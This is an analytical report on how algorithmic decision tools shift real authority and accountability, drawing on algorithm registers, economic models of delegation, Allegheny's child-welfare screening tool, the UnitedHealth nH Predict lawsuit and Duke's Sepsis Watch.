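In the last scenario, which ends in court, a civil society organisation needs evidence to sue, but the register records only that the city carried out a rights assessment and a data protection assessment. A freedom of information request might produce the documents, but they would not help much. When asked which error measures the city used, whoever completed the rights assessment answered that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

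The aldermen at the top of the diagram rely on the reported results of risk assessments when they decide whether to approve a system. If nobody has measured Avola's errors, the aldermen don't know its error rate either. In their interview questions, the researchers quote the assessment as saying that Avola lacked "proper tools" for evaluation and auditing, and ask why the city used it anyway. One city employee attributed gaps in the assessment to a lack of expertise or resources.

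All four scenarios are hypothetical. De Troya and colleagues found no evidence in the assessment that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and they do not identify anyone who lost benefits in these ways. They show that if Avola made such mistakes, the city's safeguards might not catch them, and outsiders would have trouble proving them.

### Algorithm registers as a source for maps

An outsider drawing a similar map will usually start from a register. Avola's entry was a reasonable start, since it listed the data and laws that Avola uses, the caseworker's role, and the procedures for complaints and information requests. But it did not mention that the aldermen commission and approve the tool, or that residents can also complain to the ombudsman, the data protection authority or a court. Participants could not tell from it who had carried out the risk assessments, when, or for which version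 of Avola.

Most registers have similar gaps. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) analysed 8,368 records covering 72 countries and looked for 23 kinds of information. Every register named the system and the organisation responsible for it, so the deployer is easy to identify. Only the American register had a field for appeals, and only the Dutch and American ones had a field for risks. The American register had 21 of the 23 fields, but on average agencies had filled in only about 55% of them. A register will therefore seldom show whether a person can have a decision reversed.

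It may also be unclear what an arrow on the map means. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined all 409 systems in Canada's federal register. One is a border agency tool that draws on 28 banks of personal data to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The register has almost nothing on how officers use the flags. A flag might be advice that an officer can ignore, or it might trigger a mandatory check, which would leave the officer with much less control. Das and colleagues found that entries generally covered developers and technical capabilities much better than staff training or discretion.

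Some tools are missing from registers. Canadian immigration officials use a tool called Chinook to process visa applications, but the register has no entry under that name. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews earlier work on European registers and reports similar omissions. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen found that the first registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki covered mostly uncontroversial uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. When Esther Nieuwenhuizen studied Dutch municipalities, more than half had registered nothing. A register that covers only AI may also exclude rule-based eligibility tools such as Avola, depending on how it defines AI.

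The Dutch national register has grown, and Das and Guha counted 1,507 records in mid-2026. In a letter of August 2025, the Dutch government (2025) called the register incomplete and said central government bodies had agreed to enter all their high-risk AI systems by the end of that year. The government was also considering making registration compulsory. Two months earlier, an official note from the Dutch government (2025) had advised that a legal duty would slow the work and require expensive supervision.

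Registers may help the organisations that fill them in more than they help outsiders. According to Peljto and colleagues, Nieuwenhuizen found that registering a system made civil servants consider whether it was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. Watchdogs and oversight bodies, however, found the published information of limited use, and only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. The deployer usually writes its own entry and nobody has to verify it, so a map based on a register starts from the deployer's own account.

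### Who draws the map

The Avola map has a similar weakness, because the people at its centre did not help draw it. Only six people drew maps, and none was a caseworker, a developer or a benefit recipient. The researchers left out developers because they were mainly interested in the register. But nobody asked caseworkers how they treat Avola's recommendations, although the first scenario depends on this. A recipient might have reported that the refusal letter did not mention Avola, or that the real obstacle was reaching anybody by phone.

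The study also does not show how much the workshops contributed. Some of the most serious findings, including the missing error rates and the undescribed legal tests, came from the internal rights assessment, which the city let the researchers read. An auditor with the same access could have found them without a map. Measuring the value of participation would require comparing the result with an analysis by experts alone. Leveson and Thomas, who advocate STPA, report that it has found every scenario that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. Their claim is about finding hazards, not about showing who has power.

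De Troya and colleagues give several reasons for working with intermediaries such as ombudsmen and civil society organisations. People can know that a decision has harmed them without technical or legal knowledge, but they often need such knowledge to make their case and get redress. Intermediaries have this knowledge, already act as a check on the city, and know from experience how public services can harm people. Expecting residents to study algorithms in a register also gives them one more administrative task, which many are poorly equipped for.

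These are good reasons to write registers for ombudsmen and journalists, but weaker reasons to leave recipients out of the mapping, since recipients don't need legal training to mark their own place on a map and say what is missing. An ombudsman can speak for some recipients, but mostly hears from people who complain. Someone who accepts a wrong refusal and gives up doesn't come to the ombudsman's attention, and so is left off the map.

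Two of the ombudsman's staff also had doubts. One said that their work was "more about the human interest", a completely different way of thinking from a map of systems. The other said that the link between resident and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. The researchers concede that such maps are unlikely to address the concerns of the people affected.

It is also difficult to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and advise including the parts that its designers can control to some extent. Rismani and colleagues give the example of a company repairing a roof, which can put up safety fences on that roof but not on the house next door. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) likewise treats everything beyond the stakeholders' control as environment. This advice is sensible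 for engineers, who can only fix what they control, but in a welfare office it can place the people with the least control at the edge of the diagram or leave them out.

The boundary also affects who has to change. If it surrounds only the software, the analysts will look for coding errors and ask Bizzomate to correct them. If it includes the city, they can also question the caseworkers' workload and the handling of complaints. Computer scientists often choose the narrower boundary. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that this habit can make technical fixes for unfairness ineffective or even dangerous once people use the software in practice.

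The Avola map includes parliament, which makes the benefit laws, but the choice of losses narrows the analysis. The scenarios concern eligible people who do not get benefits. If the law is harsh and Avola applies it correctly, a family can end up with no income, and the analysts would not count this as a loss. A claimants' union might have named destitution as the loss to prevent, and the city's finance department might have named payments to ineligible people. Using the same diagram, the union would look for unsafe control actions in parliament, and the finance department would look for them among lenient caseworkers. De Troya and colleagues accept that mapping is political and ask who has a say in what gets documented. In their own study, participants could add to the map, but the researchers analysed the losses.

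## The right to decide and the power to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A person can have one without the other. Avola's caseworkers, for example, have formal authority over benefit decisions, but they may simply approve whatever the tool recommends.

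### Why people approve what they could reject

Aghion and Tirole imagine a boss and a subordinate who must choose a project. Some projects would be disastrous, and at first neither person knows which. Both can put effort into finding out. The boss can overrule the subordinate at any time, and will do so after learning of a project that suits the boss better. But a boss who has learned nothing would be choosing blindly, so as long as the two want roughly similar things, it is safer to approve whatever the subordinate proposes. The subordinate then has real authority without any formal authority.

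The same thing can happen at several levels of one company. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions send them. Bosses lose more control when they have too many matters to look into or too little time before a decision is due.

A boss who gives up the right to overrule a subordinate loses control but gets more initiative, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has little reason to investigate. The subordinate may also share more information, because when their goals are far apart, a subordinate whom the boss can overrule does better to withhold facts that would help the boss intervene.

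An AI tool can put a decision-maker in the position of the uninformed boss, even though the tool has no rights or goals. A caseworker with no time to check a recommendation may approve it for the same reason the boss approves the project. The people who chose what the tool predicts and what follows from each result then hold much of the real authority.

Frequent agreement with a tool is weak evidence that the tool has gained real authority. The Dane County judge usually agreed with the bail recommendation but would mostly have made the same decisions without it, so the tool had little real authority there.

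### A model with a worker and an AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this theory to an organisation that can give the final say to a worker or to an AI. In one example, a hiring manager works with a program that filters job applications. The manager may notice things about an applicant that are not in the CV, but may also want to discriminate. In the other, a truck driver handles unusual roadworks better than the software does, but would like to go through a friend's town for lunch.

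The organisation and the worker each have a favourite option. Another option is disastrous, and doing nothing is worth zero to both. At the start, nobody knows which option is which.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| B | What the organisation gains from its own favourite option | 1 |
| b | What the worker gains from the worker's favourite option | 1 |
| α | The share of B that the organisation gains from the worker's favourite option | 0.8 |
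| β | The share of b that the worker gains from the organisation's favourite option | 0.5 |
| E | The AI's reliability, meaning the probability that it identifies the options | 0.6 or 0.9 |
| e | The worker's effort, which equals the probability that the worker identifies the options | The worker chooses it |
| g(e) | What that effort costs the worker | e²/2 |

Both α and β are greater than 0 and at most 1. A high α means the worker's choices suit the organisation well, and a high β means the organisation's choices suit the worker well.

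The organisation first decides whether the worker or the AI gets the final say. The worker, who knows how reliable the AI is, then decides how hard to search. The one without the final say reports what it has found, and the other chooses. If the worker has the final say and has identified the options, they choose their own favourite. If only the AI has identified them, the worker accepts its recommendation, which is always the organisation's favourite. If neither has, nothing happens.

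| Who has the final say | Organisation's payoff | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | eαB + (1 − e)EB | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e) |
| AI | EB + (1 − E)eαB | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e) |

The worker adds effort until the expected benefit of a little more equals the added burden. If the worker has the final say, success brings b, but failure still brings Eβb on average because the AI may find something acceptable. The gain from success is therefore (1 − Eβ)b. If the AI has the final say, the worker's search matters only when the AI fails, so the gain is (1 − E)b.

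Both gains shrink as E rises, so a better AI makes the worker try less. If the disutility of effort is e²/2, its marginal disutility is e. With b = 1, the worker therefore chooses e = 1 − Eβ with the final say and e = 1 − E without it. Since β is at most 1, the worker never tries harder when the AI has the final say. Athey and colleagues warn that humans may "fall asleep at the wheel".

### When a better tool gives a worse result

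If an AI has a reliability of 0.6, a worker with the final say chooses an effort of 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The organisation gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from what the worker finds and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 from what only the AI finds, for a total of 0.74. If the AI has the final say, the worker's effort drops to 0.4 and the organisation gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.728.

| AI reliability | Final say | Worker's effort | Organisation's payoff | Chance that neither identifies the options |
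|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Worker | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 0.6 | Worker | 0.7 | 0.74 | 12% |
| 0.6 | AI | 0.4 | 0.728 | 24% |
| 0.9 | Worker | 0.55 | 0.845 | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | AI | 0.1 | 0.908 | 9% |

With these numbers, an AI that works 60% of the time leaves the organisation worse off than no AI at all, whoever has the final say, because the organisation loses more from the worker's reduced effort than it gains from the AI. Once E passes two-thirds, giving the AI the final say is better than giving it to the worker, but having no AI is better than either until E reaches 0.75. However reliable the AI is, the organisation is never best off using it while leaving the final say with the worker.

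That last result depends heavily on the example, in which a worker without an AI never fails. If b is instead 0.5, the worker cares less and succeeds only half the time alone. An AI with a reliability of 0.3 then helps. The organisation gets 0.51 if the worker has the final say, just under 0.50 if the AI has it, and 0.40 with no AI.

Athey and colleagues also give a shortcut for deciding when the AI should have the final say. For effort costs close to e²/2, it reduces to αβ ≤ 1. This is always true, so the shortcut would always give the AI the final say, but the payoffs above favor giving it to the worker at E = 0.6. The shortcut appears to invert the ratio of the two effort levels, so the payoff formulas are safer to use.

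They conclude from the loss of effort that an organisation may do better with a worse AI. It might use a less reliable one than it could build, so that the worker keeps searching. Or it might leave the final say with the worker and use an "antagonistic" AI, which is biased towards options the worker dislikes. The worker then searches harder to avoid accepting them. An antagonistic AI helps the organisation only if the bias hurts the worker much more than it hurts the organisation.

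The paper does not test its theory on real workers. In the basic model, the AI never gives bad advice, because it either identifies the options or makes no recommendation. Real tools usually produce a score whether or not it is right, so a worker's effort also helps catch errors. The version with a biased AI relaxes this assumption but still leaves out the work of checking.

### The person who has no payoff

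Only the organisation and the worker have payoffs in the model. The job applicant has none, although the manager's wish to discriminate is one of the reasons for considering AI authority. Likewise, α measures only how well the worker's choices suit the organisation. A caseworker who wants to give claimants more help than the agency wants to give has a low α, and so does a driver who makes a detour for lunch. When α is no higher than E, the organisation always does best by giving the AI the final say.

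Suppose the example includes a third person, a patient who benefits only if the nurse's choice goes ahead. The nurse wants to keep the patient in care for longer, and the insurer wants a shorter stay. With E = 0.9, the nurse's choice has a 55% chance of going ahead when the nurse has the final say. When the AI has the final say, the nurse's choice goes ahead only if the AI fails and the nurse succeeds, which has a 1% chance. Giving the AI the final say raises the organisation's payoff from 0.845 to 0.908, but the patient loses almost all chance of benefiting.

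Other people would gain from the same change. If an employer wants fair hiring and its manager does not, a qualified applicant benefits when the employer's preferred option goes ahead. The chance of that is about 40% if the manager has authority and 90% if the AI does. Whether taking discretion away from the worker helps the decision subject depends on whose interests the worker was serving, which the model does not represent.

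### Overrides in Allegheny County

When someone reports possible child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener decides whether to "screen in" the report, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out. Since August 2016, screeners have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which turns county records on the people involved into a score from 1 to 20. The current version estimates the probability that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the county dropped this because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse.

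*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared screeners' decisions in the 19 months before the tool was introduced with those in the 17 months after. At that time, a removal score of 18 or more gave a report the label "mandatory screen-in", but the screener could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

Screeners still sent about 45% of reports for investigation, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for, but they chose different ones. Among reports with a correctly calculated score high enough for the mandatory label, the share sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71%. The tool therefore seems to have changed the outcome for about 13 in every 100 such reports. Screeners would have investigated most of the others without it.

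Staff also often overrode the label. They investigated 66% of the reports shown with the label and screened out about a third, even though screening one out required a supervisor's approval. The county's research summary cites an earlier study in which supervisors overrode it about a quarter of the time.

A software fault made it possible to check whether screeners overrode the tool in the right cases. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the screen sometimes showed scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores. Staff investigated 57% of the reports labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all reports with that label. They did even better when scores were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 but the correct one was higher, they investigated almost 60% of reports, compared with about 30% of the others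 in that range. Investigators' visits suggest that the screeners were right, since the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low and only 15% of the others in that range.

These screeners were better informed than Aghion and Tirole's boss. They had the details of the call and could look up the family's records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people who start work with a score on the screen may not develop the same skill. The study used past records, so it can't show which of these conditions mattered most. More than half of the families with a false mandatory label were still investigated, although some of them might have been anyway.

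The county has since changed the rules. If the score is 18 to 20 and there is a child under 16 in the household, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is to screen out. Supervisors can override both defaults and, according to the county, "do so regularly", but a default can still influence a decision. In interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, which the county also summarises, some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. The intake office makes more than 80 decisions a day, and Aghion and Tirole expect people under that kind of load to approve what is put in front of them.

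In other research, risk scores do not appear to have much power over child welfare workers' decisions. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match a score. If Allegheny's screeners do the same, the county has set its defaults at the two ends of the scale, where the tool already had the most influence.

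Some families may have benefited from screeners' loss of discretion. Before the tool, screeners investigated high-scoring reports about Black children more often than equally high-scoring reports about White children. According to the county, a 2023 study by Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap for the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. De-Arteaga and colleagues, whose data end in 2017, found that the tool made no significant difference to racial disparities. The county runs the tool and has an interest in the more favourable result, but the 2023 study covered a longer period and used reports unaffected by the tool for comparison.

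Allegheny County still uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The Department of Human Services' public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as a support for professional judgment, not a replacement. Once a screener has sent a report for investigation, the county withholds the score from the investigator and any later caseworker, so a high score can lead to an investigation but cannot influence the investigator's findings.

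### nH Predict and the 1% goal

A manager can give a tool more real authority without changing the software or anyone's formal rights. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, a US health insurer, partly concerns this possibility. The company sells Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the public health insurance that mainly covers older Americans. When a member needs care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital, the insurer decides how long to pay for it. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, an algorithm that projects how many days the member will stay.

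InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a report by the news outlet STAT that, according to internal documents, managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, an employee could not meet it and also support a doctor who wanted three more days. If it applied to an average, the employee could allow one patient three more days only by cutting three days from others. In either case, the employee would keep the right to recommend a longer stay but would miss a target by using it.

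The company denies that the tool makes decisions. A spokesperson told Becker's that it is "used as a guide" to inform families and care providers about what help a patient may need (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The spokesperson said that coverage decisions follow the public Medicare criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

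In 2023, the families of two deceased members sued the insurer, alleging that it used nH Predict instead of its doctors' judgment to refuse care. In February 2025 the court dismissed several of their claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue, as Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The contract claims depend on who made the decisions. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make them, and the families argue that this was untrue.

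In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) gave the families access to many of UnitedHealth's records. UnitedHealth had objected that some requests rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the court left that question for later. It ordered the company to hand over documents on whether the tool was meant to replace physicians and on the work of its internal AI Review Board. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care, but it does not have to produce the source code. The personnel records are probably more useful than the code, because they could show what happened to employees who departed from the tool's projection.

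The order also cites an October 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for claims of this kind more than doubled after the company started using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the families' account, but the company brought in the contractor and the tool at the same time, so the figure cannot separate their effects. It also does not show how many of the refusals were wrong.

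The court has not yet ruled on how accurate the tool is or how much it influenced the refusals. The families have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). In August 2026 the company was trying to add a defence based on the rule that courts will not second-guess insurance prices on file with a regulator, and the families opposed this in their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). Social media posts in September 2026 presented the lawsuit as breaking news and gave the tool a "90% error rate". Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, pointed out that the case was nearly three years old.

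### Who issues the decision and who answers for it

UnitedHealth has to answer in court for the refusals whether its doctors or its software effectively made them. At work, however, the person who has to explain a decision may have had no part in making it. *From Tool to Agent*, which draws on interviews with 16 American workers, distinguishes between agency, authority and accountability. Agency here is the role of the tool's output in the work, which may be to suggest, decide or direct, and is different from a person's formal agency. Authority concerns who issues the decision, and accountability concerns who has to justify it, explain it or bear the consequences.

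| Setting | Agency: what the tool does | Authority: who issues the decision | Accountability: who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Suggests diagnoses and flags anomalies | The doctor | The doctor |
| Banks | Approves or refuses loans | The automated system | The banker who meets the customer |
| Shift scheduling | Assigns people to tasks | The automated system | Workers, who have to comply while managers check |
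| Hiring | Recommends a candidate as the starting point | The hiring team | Anyone on the team who disagrees with the recommendation |

The bankers were in the most awkward position because customers expected them to explain decisions they had little power to change. One said of refused customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer had seen two friends in very similar situations get opposite answers, and could only apologize to the one who was refused. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed a medical problem or a natural disaster. The managers thought the system had missed something important, but they had little opportunity to record the circumstances or change the result. The study calls this mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry".

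The hiring case is closer to the reported nH Predict goal. The team could choose any candidate, but a recruiting director said that departing from the AI's recommendation "feels like the decision that needs defending". Avola's caseworkers have a similar reason to agree with the tool, since they have to write a justification only when they depart from it. To check whether its staff still have real authority, an organisation could require reasons for some agreements too.

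Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these arrangements are. The examples of each AI role also came mainly from one line of work, so the bankers' difficulties may be due as much to banking as to the division of authority. The researchers did not interview customers or patients, who might have given a different account of who is accountable to them.

Describing the loan system as having authority is also a problem. It issues the decision, but the bank chose to adopt it and can replace it, so in Aghion and Tirole's terms the bank still holds formal authority. The distinction matters to a customer who went bankrupt after an illness. If the rule for such cases is wrong, the banker at the desk can't correct it and the software will keep applying it, so the customer has to reach the people in the bank who chose the system.

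## Whose knowledge counts

The bankers who had to explain refused loans often knew the customers' circumstances but could do little with that knowledge. Expertise and formal authority are often separate. One person may understand the tool, another may know the case, and a third may have the right to decide. The first two people's knowledge affects the decision only if the third hears and believes it.

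One well-documented example is Sepsis Watch, which Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina have used since 2018. The tool warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure and death. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) report in *The Human Body is a Black Box* that about one in five patients admitted to Duke's main hospital develop sepsis, and about one in ten of those die there. Early treatment is critical, but no single test confirms the condition, and experts reviewing the same case often disagree.

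### From score to telephone call

Duke had already tried automatic alerts. For some high-risk patients, a pop-up appeared in the electronic record more than 100 times a day, and staff cancelled 86% of these alerts. The Sepsis Watch team, which included physicians, nurses and data scientists, therefore put a nurse between the software and the physician.

Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues describe the process in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. It began in the emergency department at noon on 5 November 2018. Every hour, a machine learning model used each patient's medical history, vital signs, test results and medication to estimate the risk of sepsis within the next four hours. Patients who scored above 60% appeared on a tablet as red cards. Every five minutes, a separate program checked for patients who already met the criteria for sepsis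 and showed them as black cards.

A rapid response nurse, whose main job was to help deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, monitored the tablet from outside the emergency department. For every red or black card, the nurse had to telephone the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for that patient, before moving the patient to one of two lists. If the physician decided to treat for sepsis, the nurse moved the patient to the treatment list and checked that staff gave the recommended tests and drugs on time. Otherwise, the nurse moved the patient to a list of people who did not need treatment.

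| Person | Knowledge of the tool | Knowledge of the patient | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the team built the model and how often it is right | Electronic records | Can change the software |
| Rapid response nurse | The patient's risk category | Electronic records | Calls the physician and tracks treatment, but may not diagnose or treat |
| Emergency physician | What the nurse reports by telephone | Examination, conversation and records | Diagnoses sepsis and orders treatment |
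| Emergency department nurse | Little | Direct care at the bedside | Carries out the orders |

None of these people could say why the model had given a particular patient a high score. Clinical leaders had accepted this in exchange for better predictions, partly because the treatment for sepsis is largely the same whatever caused it. But physicians still asked the nurses for reasons. Dina Sarro, who co-led the rapid response nurses, recalls in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." Some staff came up with their own explanations. One nurse wrongly thought the software searched the records for keywords, and a doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were.

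Physicians had good reason to doubt individual calls. At the 60% threshold, only about 20% of the model's warnings were correct. The model flagged about seven patients as high risk on an average day, so roughly one or two would have developed sepsis. A physician who dismissed every red card would have been right about four times out of five, but would have missed the patients the team was trying to find.

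Physicians also learned nothing new from some calls. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports one physician's complaint that ordering blood cultures, a test for infection, reliably led to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The developers had included clinicians' actions among the model's inputs because this improved its predictions, so in such cases the score partly reflected the physician's own suspicion.

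### Repair work

The calls reversed the usual direction of advice in a hospital, because a nurse who had not seen the patient was prompting the senior physician in charge. The two had often never met. *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023) quotes one nurse's reaction to the plan: "Are you kidding me?" Some physicians responded to the calls with indifference or suspicion. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that physicians had worried about being sued for malpractice if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis.

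Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the project for two years, and in their 2020 report they call the effort that made the tool usable "repair work". Data & Society, the research institute that published the report, explains that introducing an AI system breaks existing social structures, which people then have to repair before the technology can work as intended. At Duke, it disrupted the hierarchy between physicians and nurses and the way information reached the physician. Elish writes that repair "is not about recovering a status quo" (quoted in McNealy, *Sepsis Watch in Practice*, 2020).

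The nurses did most of this work. They grouped several patients into one call, avoided calling just before a shift change, and asked whether it was a good time to talk. Head nurses held pizza parties to build support among their colleagues. Nurses also began to read the patient's full chart before calling, which the designers had not planned. One nurse would mention the patient's cough and the tests already under way, to show that this was "not like, a cold call".

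The nurse's reading of the chart probably mattered more than good manners. A physician can question a nurse's account of a patient with a cough and an abnormal test result, but not a score that nobody can explain. The nurse vouched for the warning as a clinician, which gave it weight that a pop-up had lacked. But the nurses' influence had clear limits. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that there was no point in arguing with a physician who had ruled out sepsis, since the physician knew the patient and the nurse was only looking at a screen.

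The project's leaders also relied on the standing of clinicians. In the four weeks before the launch, the statisticians and developers had little contact with frontline staff, while physicians and nurses promoted the tool to their peers as a home-grown solution. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018), a study from before the launch, found that statistics convinced administrators, but frontline clinicians were more convinced by individual cases showing a mistake they might have made themselves. One physician told Elish that many doctors feared machine learning would take away their autonomy.

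The team also avoided the term "artificial intelligence" in all its communications. This may have made the tool easier to accept, but it's an uncomfortable way to win trust. Staff did get a one-page fact sheet on the model, including a warning that it didn't explain high scores. Even so, people who don't know what kind of tool they are using seem more likely to invent explanations for it.

Being tactful also took time. The protocol told nurses to call about every high-risk patient, but some waited until more information appeared in the record and they felt confident enough to call. If a physician was resuscitating someone, the nurse might not get through for an hour or two. The tool's main advantage was early warning, so these delays reduced its value. Sandhu and colleagues recommend that future programmes plan for such delays in order to keep patients safe.

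Data & Society describes repair work as often hidden and undervalued. It argues that AI projects tend to credit the work of designing a system, "typically elite and masculine forms of work", and overlook the work of making it function each day. Several of the nurses took pride in the job, though, and one preferred it to the physical work of the ward because "it allows me to step back and use my mind in a different way".

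Duke later stopped requiring a call when the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or had already started treatment. The rapid response nurse also began calling the patient's emergency department nurse about unfinished treatment, because relaying messages through the charge nurse, who managed intake, had not worked well.

### Results and later versions

The studies of Sepsis Watch give a good picture of how people worked with it. Sendak and colleagues drew on 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation by an anthropologist with independent funding, although the people who built the tool were among the authors. Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight nurses and seven emergency physicians between January and April 2019 and found that the nurses trusted the model more than the physicians. Four of the 15 interviewees had helped to develop the programme, which may have made the results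 more favourable. The researchers did not interview patients.

It is less clear whether the tool helped patients. Duke registered a clinical trial that compared care before and after the launch, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists it as completed. The team had considered a randomised trial but worried, among other things, that a small group of highly trained nurses would carry their new habits over to patients in the comparison group.

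The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reported that the hospital had doubled its compliance with the three-hour part of the national treatment standard after the launch. Its *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025) reports an 89% rise in compliance with the standard and a 27% fall in the ratio of actual to expected deaths since 2018. These improvements are large, but the organisation reporting them also built the tool. During the same period, Duke also trained staff, sent them weekly performance reports and discussed failures at monthly meetings, any of which could have improved care without a model.

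According to *Repairing Innovation*, Royer's (2020) summary of their report, Elish and Watkins themselves wondered whether care improved because the nurses' calls kept sepsis in physicians' minds, rather than because of the app's alerts. One physician described "imagining the Sepsis Watch people upstairs" looking down. If the calls were the main cause, a hospital could get much of the benefit without a model by having a nurse call regularly about sepsis. A trial could test this by giving the model's scores to only some of the nurses.

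A study at UC San Diego has a similar result and limitation. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compared two emergency departments before and after they introduced a sepsis model. Compliance with the treatment standard rose by 5 percentage points, and in-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 points. Patients received antibiotics sooner when nurses reported telling a provider about their concern, which happened in about 55% of cases. This suggests that these conversations sped up treatment, but nurses may also have spoken up more often about visibly ill patients.

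Duke still uses Sepsis Watch. The institute licensed the model to the company Cohere Med in 2019 and expanded the tool's use beyond the main hospital that June. On 24 June 2024 a second version went live in the emergency department and four other units of Duke Regional Hospital. Depending on how a hospital works, staff can now see the warnings in the web application or receive them as pages. A page about a patient who already has sepsis also lists the criteria the patient met, which gives staff at least part of the explanation that Sarro could not. In the first 60 days the system sent 614 pages. About 35% of the emergency patients who triggered one had a diagnosis of septicaemia, a term used in hospital records for sepsis or blood poisoning. Duke was still assessing whether the new version had improved care there.

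The model's predictions also appear to carry over to other hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the model at four sites in a community health system. It scored between 0.906 and 0.960 at separating patients with sepsis from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. However, the nurses' working relationships may not carry over to other hospitals, and Elish told Hao that developing the tool specifically for Duke's emergency department had been key to its success.

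### An alert that became an order

Adam Hart, a nurse with 14 years' experience at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, described his response to a sepsis alert in Scientific American's 2026 article *AI enters the exam room*. A few years earlier, an ambulance had brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to take her to a room, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

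Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so her body might not clear the extra fluid, which could build up in her lungs. Hart explained this, but the charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

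The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case. Its spokesperson described AI as one tool among many, meant to support staff judgement rather than replace it. That may well be the hospital's policy, and the physician was free to choose a different treatment, but Hart was not. The charge nurse treated the alert and the protocol as enough to settle the matter, so Hart had to disobey an instruction in order to use relevant knowledge of the patient.

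At Duke, an alert led to a question for the physician, who could say no without breaking a rule. In Henderson, the protocol attached a treatment to the alert, and a nurse could stop that treatment only by refusing an order. Anyone could see the woman's catheter, but it changed her treatment only when a physician with the authority to prescribe, who happened to be within earshot, took Hart's side.

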